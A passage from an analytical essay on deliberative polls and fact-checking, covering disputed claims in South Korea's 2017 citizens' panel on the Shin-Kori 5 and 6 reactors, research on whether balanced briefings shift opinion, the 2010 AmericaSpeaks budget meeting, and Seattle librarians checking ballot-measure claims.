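The coalition argued that renewable energy led the market, saying that 417 gigawatts of wind capacity, 229 of solar and 27 of nuclear were built worldwide between 2000 and 2015. The society called the nuclear figure false. Using data from the International Atomic Energy Agency, it counted 67 new reactors with a combined capacity of 54 gigawatts. It explained that the coalition's figure left out new reactors that were idle for maintenance or licensing reviews.

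The society was right about the sentence as written, because the coalition had said "built", which includes idle reactors. Someone who wanted to know how much the industry had grown might prefer a third number, the change in total operating capacity. In the society's own table, that capacity rose by only 33 gigawatts, from 350 to 383, because old reactors closed as new ones opened.

Correcting the figure would not have changed the coalition's conclusion, since wind and solar capacity together came to 646 gigawatts. But capacity is the most a plant can produce, and wind and solar plants often produce much less because the wind or sunshine is weak. The society's objection didn't mention this, though participants comparing energy sources needed to know it more than they needed the correction. If reactors average 80% of their capacity, wind farms 25% and solar farms 15%, for example, the new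 wind and solar plants would produce about three times as much electricity as the new reactors, despite having 12 times the capacity.

#### Japanese electricity prices: a rise of 4% or 25%

Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, so its electricity prices are relevant to what giving up nuclear power would cost. The coalition wrote that Japanese prices rose by 4% for households and 16% for industry between 2010 and 2014. In France, which gets about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, prices rose by 25% and 18%.

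The society replied with figures from Japan's economy ministry. Households paid 20.37 yen per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 25.51 in 2014, a 25% rise, and the price for industry rose 38%. The coalition's numbers were lower because they were in dollars, converted at each year's exchange rate. The two sets are consistent if the yen lost about 17% of its value against the dollar, so neither contains a calculation error.

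The yen figures are the right ones for this question, though, because Japanese households earn and pay their bills in yen, and a fall in the currency doesn't make their electricity cheaper. This was the society's best objection. It accused the coalition of deliberate distortion, but international tables often list prices in dollars, and someone may have copied the figures from one. Experts who compared the figures with such a table would have found that they matched.

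The society was less careful about France. It attributed the price increase there mainly to taxes and levies, including support for renewable energy, but used 2008 to 2015 instead of 2010 to 2014. Even the correct Japanese figure can't show how much of the rise came from closing reactors, since other things also affect prices.

#### Evacuation: 22 hours or five and a half

The coalition wrote that people might have as little as seven hours to escape after an accident at Shin-Kori 5 or 6. It added that a simulation by a nuclear safety institute had found that evacuation would take more than 22 hours. The society wanted the passage deleted, saying the simulation rested on "wrong assumptions". It cited the state company's estimate of five and a half hours, which followed an American guideline, and set out the assumptions behind both estimates.

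| | Simulation the coalition cited | Estimate the society cited |
|---|---|---|
| Area to evacuate | Everyone within 20 km | Everyone within 10 km, and 20% of residents out to 16 km |
| People | 1.7 million | 158,000 |
| Transport | 566,667 cars, with three people in each | 47,860 vehicles, including buses and ambulances, plus rail |
| Traffic control on main roads | None | Yes |
| Time needed | 22 hours | 5.5 hours |

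People with seven hours to evacuate would escape in time under one estimate but not the other. Both estimates could be accurate, because they describe different scenarios. The first is for clearing a large area if the authorities did not manage traffic. The second is for a much smaller area and assumes that four out of five people just outside it stay at home.

Engineers can improve the traffic model, but they can't determine by calculation how large an area a country should be ready to evacuate. There is a case for planning for 20 km, since the Japanese authorities evacuated everyone within that distance of the Fukushima plant, but assuming that the police would leave every main road uncontrolled is pessimistic. Participants would have learned more from seeing both estimates with their assumptions than from either figure alone or from the blank space that the society asked for.

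#### Tritium in a child's urine

In another passage, the coalition described people living near the Wolsong nuclear plant who wanted to move away after tests found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in their bodies. It said the tests had also found tritium in a five-year-old's urine.

The society did not deny any of this, but it wanted the passage deleted because it considered the dose negligible and thought the example spread fear. It calculated that the most exposed residents received a radiation dose of about 0.0006 millisieverts a year from tritium. That is less than a thousandth of the legal limit, and about a seventeenth of the level below which international bodies see no need for controls. Natural potassium in the body gives every Korean about 0.24 millisieverts a year, or 400 times as much.

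Without these comparisons, a reader who learned of the tritium would probably overestimate the danger. That is a reason to print the dose next to the finding, but not to delete the passage. Deleting it would also have hidden that some people who live near a reactor want to leave. A parent may accept the society's figure and still object that nobody asked permission to expose the child. Calling a dose negligible is a value-laden factual claim, because it means deciding that the dose is too small to care about.

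The society treated another true statement in the same way. The coalition wrote that the company had not assessed the effects of a severe accident when it applied to build the reactors. The society wanted this passage removed, arguing that the rules at the time excluded severe accidents and that the assessment would come with the application for an operating licence. But even if the company obeyed the rules, they may not have been strict enough.

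#### Finland's containment requirement

One objection again concerned whether the reactor was safe. The coalition wrote that Finland had judged the design of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 to fall short of its safety standards. It added that the version meant for export to Europe had a double containment building and a "core catcher", a structure that holds melted fuel, while the Korean version had neither. The society answered that the Finnish project had ended because of the customer's finances. It also argued that the two versions were equally safe because they had the same figure for core damage.

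That figure, the core-damage frequency, measures how often fuel melts. Containment buildings and core catchers mostly limit what escapes after a melt, so two designs can have the same frequency but release different amounts of radioactivity. The society also argued that the Korean design floods the reactor cavity with water, which does the same job as a core catcher. An engineer could test that claim, but it was outside the experts' remit.

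### The Chernobyl testimony

The coalition's chapter also quoted two people from Svetlana Alexievich's *Voices from Chernobyl*. A nine-year-old boy in hospital tells his mother he can't bear the pain and asks her to let him die. A father says his seven-year-old daughter died because of Chernobyl and complains that officials want him to wait for scientific proof.

The society asked for the quotations to be removed. It called *Voices from Chernobyl* a novel with no scientific basis, and objected that nobody had proved a link between these illnesses and the accident. The coalition kept the quotations without adding a footnote. The book is actually a collection of Alexievich's interviews with people who lived through the disaster. But the society was right that the father's belief about the cause of his daughter's death is a factual claim, and a doctor can rarely trace one child's illness to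 radiation.

Testimony like this helps readers imagine what the people at risk could suffer, which statistics cannot do, and this is relevant to how much weight readers give a rare disaster. But it can also make a rare event feel likely. Chernobyl was also a Soviet reactor with a very different design from South Korea's. A footnote could have explained both the uncertain cause and the different reactor without removing the father's words. The two camps had agreed to use footnotes for such disagreements, but nobody enforced the rule here.

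### Disputes outside the sourcebook

The experts checked only the sourcebook, though participants heard many claims elsewhere. At the orientation, a professor representing each camp spoke for half an hour. *Citizens' Panel Selected for Shin-Kori 5 and 6* (2017), a trade magazine report, gives their main figures. Hong Jong-ho, for the coalition, argued that finishing the reactors would cost another 7.6 trillion won, and that the country should spend this money on renewable energy instead. Jeong Beom-jin replied that the reactors would produce electricity worth 184 trillion won over 60 years.

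Jeong's figure of 184 trillion won is hard to reconcile with the price of nuclear power. Two 1,400-megawatt reactors running continuously at full power for 60 years would produce about 1.47 trillion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour would have to sell for 125 won to reach Jeong's total, but nuclear plants received 68 won in 2016, according to the Korean Nuclear Society's own table. Jeong may have used the price that customers pay or allowed for inflation, but an audience hearing the two totals could not have known that. The comparison also set a construction cost against sales without subtracting the cost of fuel, staff or waste.

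In Hankyoreh's *I Was on the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 Citizens' Panel* (2017), a participant who had come to the orientation from a night shift without sleeping recalled finding the case for resuming construction somewhat more persuasive that day.

The video lectures drew a further complaint on 8 October, when the Korean Nuclear Society published *Serious Errors in Lecture 6* (2017), a list of 14 alleged errors in the coalition's closing lecture. Some were easy to check, such as the coalition's claim that 3 trillion won from a Korean reactor deal in the United Arab Emirates had gone to the American firm Bechtel. The society put the sum at 30 billion won. Others were matters of rhetoric, such as the coalition's remark that for people near a reactor every day is an accident.

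At least one of the claims was a matter of real scientific dispute. The coalition said that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. The society responded by citing a United Nations committee's finding that studies had not confirmed an increase in risk below 100 millisieverts. Both statements may be true, since an effect can be too small for any study to detect. The society nevertheless listed the coalition's claim as an error, along with the claim about the payment to Bechtel.

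The same subject came up again during the final weekend. Joo and colleagues report that on the second day the experts contradicted each other about low doses of radiation and cancer rates near nuclear plants. On the third day, they disagreed about whether the country would have enough electricity without new reactors. Few participants looked anything up in the sourcebook during their small-group discussions. According to the coalition, someone demanded that the experts settle who was right before the discussion continued.

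### Who should have done the checking?

After losing, the coalition also concluded, in a review that Joo and colleagues quote, that it should have formed a fact-checking team. It complained that three days of debate had not resolved a single disputed point, and thought its arguments had needed more time because Koreans had heard for decades that nuclear power was necessary, safe and cheap. Kim Hyung-geun, an environmental campaigner from Ulsan who observed the poll for the anti-nuclear side, blamed the government. Kim wrote that the government knew the two camps had unequal power and knowledge, and should have supplied the information and checked the facts itself.

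This seems to conflict with the coalition's refusal to let experts check its arguments in September. The two positions are compatible if the coalition objected to those particular experts rather than to having its arguments checked. But the government was poorly placed to do the checking, since Moon had already announced that the country would move away from nuclear power. The pro-construction side was complaining about a government website that promoted this policy, and would hardly have accepted the same government's rulings on radiation or cost.

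In 2019, Joo and colleagues interviewed a participant, a moderator and a specialist in conflict resolution. The interviewees remembered people calling for a fact-check during the poll, but doubted that both camps would have trusted a neutral text even if someone had written one. They also said that some of the disputed claims were impossible to verify in practice.

In its official report on the participatory survey, the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 Public Deliberation Committee endorsed the saying that "truth lies between positions", and added that the same holds for justice. This is sensible advice for questions such as how to weigh cheap electricity against the risk of an accident, but it works badly for factual questions such as how much nuclear capacity has been built since 2000. If one camp writes 27 gigawatts and the other 54, the answer depends on what they count, so they shouldn't compromise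 on 40.

### What the participants decided

In the final survey, 59.5% of participants chose to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it for good. Moon accepted the result, and construction resumed. On nuclear power in general, 53.2% wanted to reduce it in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to keep relying on it. Participants rated safety as their most important concern, with an average of 6.7 out of 7. Many of them evidently thought the two reactors were safe enough to finish.

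Most people did not change sides. Joo and colleagues report that 161 of the 471 participants were undecided in the first survey. Of these, 81 ended up in favour of resuming and 73 against. Another 23 people switched from stopping to resuming, and 10 switched the other way. Together, these changes widened the lead for resuming by about 34 people, or 7 percentage points. Much of the final 19-point lead therefore existed before anyone had opened the sourcebook, so the sourcebook's errors could have had only a limited effect on which side won.

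The verification committee found that opinions changed significantly both before and during the final weekend. Before the weekend, participants had little more than the orientation, the sourcebook and the videos. The early change fits poorly with the America in One Room organisers' view that information alone does little to change people's minds, though news coverage may have contributed. By the end, 68.5% of participants answered at least six of eight knowledge questions correctly. But those who learned more were no more likely to change their minds, so the committee saw no proof that deliberation had caused the shift. The questions may have missed the facts that mattered to people, however.

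Both camps attributed the result to the information participants had received. In *A Warm Welcome for the Recommendation on Shin-Kori 5 and 6*, National Solidarity to Save Nuclear Power (2017) noted that support for resuming construction had grown from survey to survey, and took this as a sign of the power of accurate information. It also complained there that much of the information had been exaggerated or distorted. The opposing coalition accepted the outcome and praised the participants' seriousness, but blamed a "tilted playing field" and the activities of the state company and the institutes.

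The two camps swapped roles over the second result, the committee's recommendation to reduce nuclear power. The Korean Nuclear Society rejected it, arguing that the government had set up the poll to decide only about two reactors. The society also pointed out that keeping or expanding nuclear power had been more popular than reducing it in every survey except the last, and by 4.8 points among the 20,006 people in the first. The objection about the mandate is fair, but the other is weaker because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think after deliberating. The society relied on that principle when it accepted the same participants' verdict on the reactors.

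### Japan's 2012 energy poll

Japan's government held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. The poll asked what share of electricity nuclear power should provide in 2030. In *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, Matsui (2020) compares the Japanese and South Korean polls and reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in the Japanese one.

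The Japanese and Korean participants answered different questions, so their conclusions about nuclear power were less opposed than they appear. The Japanese poll was about the country's energy supply in the distant future, while the main Korean question was about two reactors on which the country had already spent a great deal. Both polls also asked about phasing out nuclear power, and Matsui finds that support for this grew in Korea as well as in Japan.

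Matsui also describes the Japanese sample as much less representative than the Korean one and the Japanese government as much less committed to the result, so the size of the Japanese shift is uncertain. No interested parties took part in the Japanese poll. The Korean arrangement led to a boycott, a late sourcebook and 12 unresolved objections, but it also gave each camp a reason to look for mistakes in the other's chapter. Without the Korean Nuclear Society's complaint, few people would have learned that the figures for Japanese electricity prices were in dollars.

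## Whether balanced briefings push opinion in one direction

Both camps in the South Korean poll believed that the information participants received had influenced the result. A single poll can't show whether a briefing was slanted, because opinion may also move when people learn something true. Many polls together can show more, because if organisers tend to favour one side, or if deliberation does so whatever they intend, opinion should move in the same direction across many issues.

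Some critics expect balanced briefings to push opinion in one direction. The American judge Richard Posner suggested in 2004 that many supporters of deliberation wanted "to change specific political outcomes", and he suspected a power grab by articulate people. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) tested this kind of suspicion in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, using deliberative polls from the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark.

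### Sixty-five statements rated for their values

The raw data from the polls were not public, but Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy had published the survey items on which average opinion changed significantly. This gave Gastil and colleagues 65 statements on subjects such as the Iraq war, the euro, the British monarchy and health insurance. For each, they calculated the change in support, so a rise from 36% to 51% counted as +15.

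Two or three trained coders then rated every statement on five scales, without knowing what the researchers expected to find. Three of the scales ran from conservative to liberal, from a preference for hierarchy to egalitarianism, and from individualism to collectivism. The other two were cosmopolitanism, which meant seeing issues across borders instead of from a national point of view, and sustainability, which meant protecting the welfare of future generations.

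Gastil and colleagues then correlated the ratings with the changes in support. A positive correlation means opinion tended to move towards statements expressing that value.

| Value | All 65 statements | 25 empirical statements |
|---|---|---|
| Liberalism | 0.02 | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Cosmopolitanism | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Sustainability | −0.13 (not significant) | No notable link |
| Egalitarianism | 0.17 (marginal) | No notable link |
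| Collectivism | 0.11 (marginal) | 0.53 |

Opinion did not drift to the left or the right overall, which is evidence against a strong political bias, although the sample was too small to detect a weak one. Opinion did move towards cosmopolitan statements, but the correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the shifts. The result for collectivism is doubtful. Gastil and colleagues report that chance would produce it 9% of the time, but for a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements the figure should be about 19%, so one of the two printed numbers is probably wrong.

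The statements are also less independent than the analysis assumes. Twelve of the 65 concern Britain's or Denmark's relations with the European Union, and eight concern which energy option to pursue first. Someone who comes to like the EU over a weekend will probably change several answers. A few polls about Europe could therefore have produced much of the cosmopolitan shift. Because the analysis leaves out items that did not change, it cannot show how common such shifts are.

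After seeing their first results, Gastil and colleagues divided the statements into 25 empirical beliefs, such as that free trade means more jobs because a country can sell more abroad, 19 personal opinions and 21 policy recommendations. The shifts towards cosmopolitan and collectivist statements were strongest among the empirical beliefs. The correlation with liberalism was positive for empirical beliefs but negative for policy recommendations (−0.26, not significant). Gastil and colleagues suggest that deliberation might encourage liberal beliefs about the world alongside conservative views on policy.

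Five values and three kinds of statement gave 15 correlations, of which one or two would pass a 10% threshold by chance. If the pattern is real, it matters for where organisers draw the line between facts and values. Claims such as the one about trade and jobs, which Fishkin and Luskin call "empirical premises", may be where a briefing has the most influence.

### Four explanations for a drift

If deliberation does make people more cosmopolitan, one possible reason is that the facts favour cosmopolitan policies. If Britain gets richer by trading with its neighbours, people who learn this will think better of the EU, and a briefing that left their opinion unchanged would have failed to inform them. A neutral process can therefore move opinion in one direction.

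The people who write and review the briefings may also share an outlook that biases their work unintentionally. If they all take the benefits of trade for granted, for example, they may not notice that they have left out towns that lost their factories.

Gastil and colleagues focus on the social setting. Participants are asked to look for the common good, which may put them in a collectivist frame of mind when they fill in the final survey. Some conservative principles, such as holding people responsible for their own misfortune, are also uncomfortable to express in a diverse group.

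Finally, the organisers choose the topics and proposals. If they include many expensive ideas that participants have never heard anyone criticise, support for those ideas will probably fall, as it did for several Democratic proposals at America in One Room. With a different list, an equally fair briefing could have shifted opinion the other way.

All four explanations predict a drift, but experiments could separate them.

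| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts favour one side | Have rival teams write separate briefings and assign them to participants at random | Opinion moves the same way with either briefing |
| The briefing is slanted | The same experiment | Opinion moves towards the side that wrote the briefing |
| The social setting favours some values | Give everyone one briefing, but let only a random half discuss it | Opinion moves towards those values only among people who talk |
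| The choice of topics matters | Draw the proposals at random from the programmes of all parties | The drift disappears |

The experiment with rival briefings would be stronger evidence than a board's assurance that it has checked the text, though both teams might share the same mistake.

Without experiments of this kind, researchers have struggled to explain the shifts they find. In 2009, citizens from across the European Union took part in a deliberative poll called Europolis. Compared with a control group, they became more liberal on immigration, greener and more favourable to the EU, which resembles the cosmopolitan shift in the earlier polls. Researchers tested five explanations, including greater knowledge, the quality of the discussion and pressure to conform, and found none satisfactory.

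### Did the people who learned most change most?

Organisers often point to learning as evidence that a poll worked as intended. The main example is the first deliberative poll, in which 301 British people met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. The Independent newspaper drafted the briefing. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) report in *Considered Opinions* that average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 items.

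Participants' views on crime moved left on some questions but not on others. Agreement that more offenders should go to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, while support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. But participants also became more supportive of firm discipline in schools and less inclined to see reducing unemployment and poverty as the way to cut crime. Support for the death penalty hardly changed.

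They also learned a good deal. The share who knew that Britain had more prisoners than any other country in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%.

Luskin and colleagues combined the items into five policy areas and estimated how each person's change of opinion depended on their knowledge and on how far their initial opinion was from those of the rest of their small group. In four areas, people who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end moved further with the general trend than people who answered none correctly. The difference was 7% to 10% of the full scale, compared with average shifts of 3% to 6%. In the fifth area, which covered discipline, parenting and television violence, knowledge made no difference.

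Luskin and colleagues conclude that the participants who knew most at the end, and had presumably learned most, changed their opinions most. They measured learning by the final score instead of the gain because someone who already knows six of the seven answers can improve by only one, however much they learn. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people with higher final scores learned more. Three of the seven questions were about politics in general, such as the number of MPs, and participants did no better on these at the end. The final score therefore partly separates people who follow politics from people who don't.

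Even if learning were measured perfectly, a correlation between learning and opinion change would not show that the briefing was neutral. If a briefing contained only true facts that count against prison, the most diligent readers would learn the most from it and turn against prison the most. The same would happen with a balanced briefing if the evidence as a whole counted against prison. The correlation might also appear because some people put in more effort, and so both remember more facts and reconsider more of their opinions.

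Two of the four Manchester questions about the legal system had answers suggesting that Britain already imprisoned a lot of people. None covered, for example, how many crimes offenders commit while serving a sentence outside prison. The totals also don't account for population or the amount of crime. A more informative test would include facts that each side thinks important and score each side's facts separately. If participants learned many of one side's facts but few of the other's, the organisers would have reason to review the briefing.

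### Pressure within the small groups

The same study provides some evidence on whether participants were merely conforming to their small groups. If they were, opinion within each group should become more uniform, and groups that leaned one way should lean further. Luskin and colleagues examined 20 groups on five policy areas, which gave 100 cases. Opinion became more uniform in 53 of them, and groups moved away from the average starting opinion of all participants in 51. Both figures are close to what chance would produce.

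Later evidence is similar. Across 21 deliberative polls and 2,601 group-issue pairs, groups showed no strong tendency to become more uniform or more extreme, or to adopt the views of their socially advantaged members. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization*, which uses random assignment to discussion groups on American fiscal policy, also reports persuasion without the polarisation that researchers usually find in small groups.

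These tests can detect pressures that differ between groups, but they are much less able to detect an influence that every group shares. For example, if participants in every group were reluctant to sound harsh in front of strangers, the overall average would shift without any one group becoming more extreme. Detecting that shared influence would require a comparison with people who did not take part in a discussion.

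### Separating the briefing from the discussion

Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the briefing, the small groups, the expert panels and the weeks of anticipation. A later experiment around New Haven, Connecticut, came closer to doing so. Participants discussed two local issues, an airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, in a randomly assigned order, and the researchers measured opinion on both issues halfway through.

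J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that people who had already discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had so far discussed only the airport had not changed theirs at all. It concludes that the on-site deliberations caused most of the change.

This supports the America in One Room organisers' view that reading alone does little, though it fits less well with the Korean poll, where opinion changed before the final weekend. A briefing can still influence opinion through the discussion. To measure that effect, researchers would have to vary the briefing and keep the discussion the same, the reverse of what the New Haven experiment did.

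In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators for a field experiment comparing public deliberation with private reflection on immigration reform. This design can isolate the effect of the social setting if both groups receive the same information.

In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), the support that participants voiced for a position during discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinion would shift, particularly when they justified it well. Novel arguments had no such advantage. This is more consistent with persuasion by reasons than with mere conformity, but it doesn't show where the reasons came from. Good facts make a position easier to justify, so if a briefing gives one side more of them, that side may win the discussion because its arguments are better.

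### A prediction about the American budget

In most of these studies, researchers looked for a bias after the event. But critics of "Our Budget, Our Economy", a 2010 public meeting on the US federal budget, predicted which way its materials would push people. AmericaSpeaks, a non-profit that ran large public meetings, held the event on 26 June in 19 communities linked by video, and volunteers ran 38 smaller conversations elsewhere. AmericaSpeaks' interim report to Congress, *Finding Common Ground on Our Fiscal Future* (2010), puts the total at 3,500 people.

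This was a town meeting, not a deliberative poll. Anyone interested could register, although the organisers recruited people from under-represented groups and seated participants at random. In their evaluation of the event, *The Difference that Deliberation Makes*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2010) found that 80% of participants were very interested in politics, compared with 40% of people in a telephone survey of the same six cities, and that 33% called themselves liberal, compared with 18% in the survey.

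The task was to cut the deficit projected for 2025 by $1.2 trillion, or about half. Participants chose from a workbook of 42 spending cuts and tax increases, which estimated how much money each would save or raise and gave arguments for and against it. The workbook did not offer accepting higher deficits as an option, but participants could suggest their own options and choose packages that missed the target. Like the goal of Net Zero in the 2021 climate poll, the target settled a question of value before the discussion began, in this case how much debt the country should accept.

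#### Who paid and who checked

The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the Kellogg Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation funded the event, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Americans Come Together to Send Strong Message to Congress about Fiscal Future*. Peterson, a billionaire investment banker, had campaigned for decades to cut Medicare and Social Security, the federal pension programme. The Nation, citing the Washington Post, reported that his foundation had given AmericaSpeaks nearly $2.4 million.

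A committee of 30 fiscal policy experts helped draft the background booklet and vetted the workbook. Esterling and colleagues describe its members as ranging from conservative to liberal, and their organisations included the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute. Even so, a staff member at the institute who had commented on drafts had reservations about the result. They wrote in HuffPost that they would have written the documents differently, but that the documents gave valuable context and a wide, though incomplete, range of options.

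#### The critics' case

Five days before the event, the economist Dean Baker predicted that its framing of the problem "virtually guarantees" that most participants would choose big cuts to Social Security and Medicare. He called the event propaganda in *America Speaks Back* (2010).

Most of Baker's objections concerned omissions. The booklet did not discuss how the collapse of the housing bubble had increased the debt, or how much wealth older workers had lost. It did not mention that the average hourly wage would buy 20% more by 2025, which might make a small tax increase easier to accept. It also did not explain that the long-term deficit came largely from the high price of American health care. Baker wrote that if the United States spent as much per person as other rich countries, the projections would show huge surpluses. In a later piece for CEPR, the think tank he co-directed, he complained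 that AmericaSpeaks had told participants that health care reform was off the table.

Baker also accused the booklet of one plain error, the warning that rising deficits can weaken the dollar. In standard economics, he argued, deficits raise interest rates, which strengthens the dollar. That is the usual textbook result, but a country can also borrow so much that investors lose confidence in its currency. The booklet's wording, that deficits "can" weaken the dollar, is defensible, though readers should also have learned that deficits may strengthen it.

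The political scientists Benjamin Page and Lawrence Jacobs also argued, in Truthout's *Proof the Americans Public Doesn't Want Social Security Cuts*, that the materials were one-sided and overstated the "crisis" in Social Security. The materials referred to "larger and larger imbalances" in its funding. A forecast can show a shortfall, but calling it a crisis means judging how hard it would be to close. Page and Jacobs noted that workers paid the tax that funds the programme only on earnings up to $106,800, and that removing this limit would eliminate most of the shortfall. A reader who knew that might see the same forecast as a reason to remove the limit.

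#### The organisers' defence

AmericaSpeaks could point to its committee and to the arguments on both sides in the workbook. Its founder and president, Carolyn Lukensmeyer, defended the event by describing how people had behaved. In *Honest Debate, Not Partisan Rhetoric Can Guide Fiscal Policy* (2011), she wrote that members of the conservative Tea Party movement and activists from the progressive group MoveOn had sat together, talked civilly and drawn up a budget package. Her article appeared in the Fiscal Times, a news service that Peterson had set up. Civility is an achievement on such a divisive subject, but it does not answer Baker, because people can be civil while relying on an incomplete booklet.

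Esterling and colleagues report that 73% of participants agreed that the meeting was fair and unbiased and 19% disagreed, while 97% said that people had listened to one another respectfully. The fairness question was more direct than those behind the published ratings from the 2021 climate poll.

#### What participants chose

Esterling and colleagues surveyed participants at the start and end of the day about six ways to reduce the deficit. Average opinion changed little, but many individuals' views did change. The table gives the share who became more and less supportive of each option. "Neutral" means people who at first neither supported nor opposed that option.

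| Option | Liberals | Neutral | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income tax on the very wealthy | 7% more, 12% less | 48% more, 24% less | 24% more, 12% less |
| Raise taxes on the middle class as well as the wealthy | 21% more, 28% less | 33% more, 41% less | 28% more, 13% less |
| Create a federal sales tax | 18% more, 39% less | 23% more, 48% less | 19% more, 19% less |
| Cut defence spending | 19% more, 8% less | 68% more, 13% less | 39% more, 9% less |
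| Cut discretionary programmes by 5% | 32% more, 26% less | 47% more, 32% less | 21% more, 19% less |
| Cut the growth of Social Security, Medicare and similar programmes | 28% more, 19% less | 49% more, 30% less | 27% more, 18% less |

Baker was right about the direction of change on Social Security and Medicare, since more people in every group moved towards restraining them than away. But the question was about slower growth, not the big cuts he had predicted. The shift towards cutting defence was larger among conservatives and neutrals. In votes on specific options, 85% of participants favoured raising the limit on earnings subject to the Social Security tax, according to Truthout. The MacArthur Foundation reports that Social Security was the spending item most participants wanted to preserve. Two days after the event, Baker wrote in a piece for CEPR (2010) that things had not quite gone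 as planned.

The booklet may have been slanted even though his main prediction failed. The participants were more liberal and more interested in politics than the public, and many already had firm views on Social Security, so they may have resisted a slant that would have persuaded others. The booklet was also available online before the event, so any early influence would have shown up in the first survey, where participants were more willing than the telephone sample to restrain these programmes.

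The evaluation has its own limits. The MacArthur Foundation paid for both the evaluation and part of the event, and Fung, one of the evaluators, had publicly defended the event, according to HuffPost. Esterling and colleagues nevertheless acknowledged that the event was narrowly framed from some points of view.

On one question, the participants did differ from ordinary poll respondents in the direction critics feared. Page and Jacobs report that 52% supported raising the age for full Social Security benefits to 69, whereas in a survey earlier that year 63% of Americans opposed raising it to 70. The booklet may have caused the difference, but so may the discussion, the make-up of the audience or the $1.2 trillion target. In an ordinary poll, people can reject every painful option without having to find the money elsewhere.

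## Fact-checking during deliberation in Washington and Oregon

Vetting a text in advance, as the organisers of the American budget event did, cannot cover claims people make once a debate has started. Organisers in Washington and Oregon have tried checking claims during debates about ballot measures, which are proposed laws that citizens vote on directly. In Washington, public librarians researched a claim when a website user asked them to. In Oregon, about two dozen randomly chosen citizens question the campaigns and then vote on which claims to present to other voters as findings.

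### Asking a librarian

According to GeekWire (2012), users of the Living Voters Guide, the Washington website, summarised each argument in fewer than 140 characters and could add details. Other users added the points they found persuasive to their own lists of pros and cons, and popular points moved up the page, so a false claim could rise to the top if enough people believed it.

Some users of the Living Voters Guide said they didn't know which points to trust. Alan Borning, a computer scientist on the project, gave the example of a claim that a measure would cost the state millions of dollars in revenue (University of Washington, *Living Voters Guide adds fact-checking by Seattle librarians for 2012 election*, 2012). So for the three weeks before the November 2012 election, users could click a button to ask the Seattle Public Library to check a point. A librarian spent up to two hours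 on the research, a second librarian reviewed the answer, and the library posted it with citations within 48 hours.

To prepare, the library's staff read the previous year's discussions on the site, sorted the comments into types and worked out which ones they could verify, according to the Urban Libraries Council's *Living Voters Guide*. Bo Kinney, one of the librarians, told a student reporter that they could not evaluate opinions or hypothetical claims and were not qualified to do legal research (Elson, 2012, *Crowd-sourced Voters Guide gets librarian fact-checkers*). If a point combined a fact with an opinion, they checked only the fact, according to Sukrit V's summary of the paper by Kriplean and colleagues.

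These limits excluded much of what voters needed to know. Before an election, every claim about what a measure will do is hypothetical, including Borning's example about lost revenue. A librarian could have compared that claim with the state's fiscal impact statement, which the site provided for each measure, but this would have established only what officials expected the measure to cost. On legal questions, such as what a measure would permit or forbid, the librarians could only link to relevant material.

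The librarians checked claims they could look up, much as the organisers of America in One Room had built their knowledge questions around facts with a published answer. They were not simply separating facts from values, because predictions and legal claims are not value judgments.

### Checking claims about schools and families

One user asked about the claim that "37 percent of students attending charter schools receive a worse educational outcome". Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run, and Washington was voting on whether to allow them. Chance Hunt, who managed the library's partnerships, told Elson that the librarians had found a study supporting the claim. The librarians also linked to other studies with different results.

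The figure probably comes from a 2009 study by Stanford's Center for Research on Education Outcomes, which found that 37% of charter schools did worse than comparable traditional schools, 17% did better and 46% did about the same. If so, the user's claim contained a mistake, because the study counted schools, not students. The claim also left out the 63% of schools that did no worse. A careful check could correct the mistake, but the links to other studies did more to address the omission than a verdict on one sentence could.

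Another request, about the measure on same-sex marriage, concerned a user's claim that the children of same-sex couples did better than other children. Hunt took this to mean that they were more successful, happier or healthier. Researchers can measure each of these, but children may do better on one and worse on another, and deciding which matters most for a child is a value judgment. The librarians posted several pieces of research. In *Living Voters Guide*, a local radio report (Ojdrovic-Phillips, 2012), Hunt said that users then added studies of their own.

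### Three verdicts

The librarians labelled each claim "accurate", "questionable" or "unverifiable". According to Sukrit V, the designers chose "questionable" because "wrong" or a red cross would have been harder on the person who posted the claim. But "questionable" doesn't distinguish a claim that the evidence refutes from one that is merely doubtful. The radio report nevertheless said that librarians found some statements "factually incorrect".

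The labels also did not suit a claim with evidence on both sides. "Accurate" would overstate the support for a figure that some studies contradict, while "unverifiable" would suggest that there was no evidence to find. Hunt told Elson that the library aimed to say whether a statement was accurate, without calling it true or false or its author right or wrong. Few readers would see a difference between "accurate" and "true", but the distinction makes more sense if the librarians saw their task as reporting what sources contain, which is closer to their usual work than ruling on a dispute.

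### How many people asked, and how users reacted

The librarians answered 55 requests from 30 people. American Libraries reported that the organisers expected at least 15,000 people to use the guide that year. If that many did, at most one user in 500 asked for a check, and this small group decided which claims the librarians examined. Partisans could have used the button to harass the other side, but they would have risked having an opponent's claim marked "accurate".

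Many of the checks came late. Elson reported on 31 October that the librarians had answered 27 requests and were working on five more, so at least 23 of the 55 requests arrived in roughly the last week. Washington votes by post, and people already had their ballots by then, so anyone who had voted early could no longer use those later answers.

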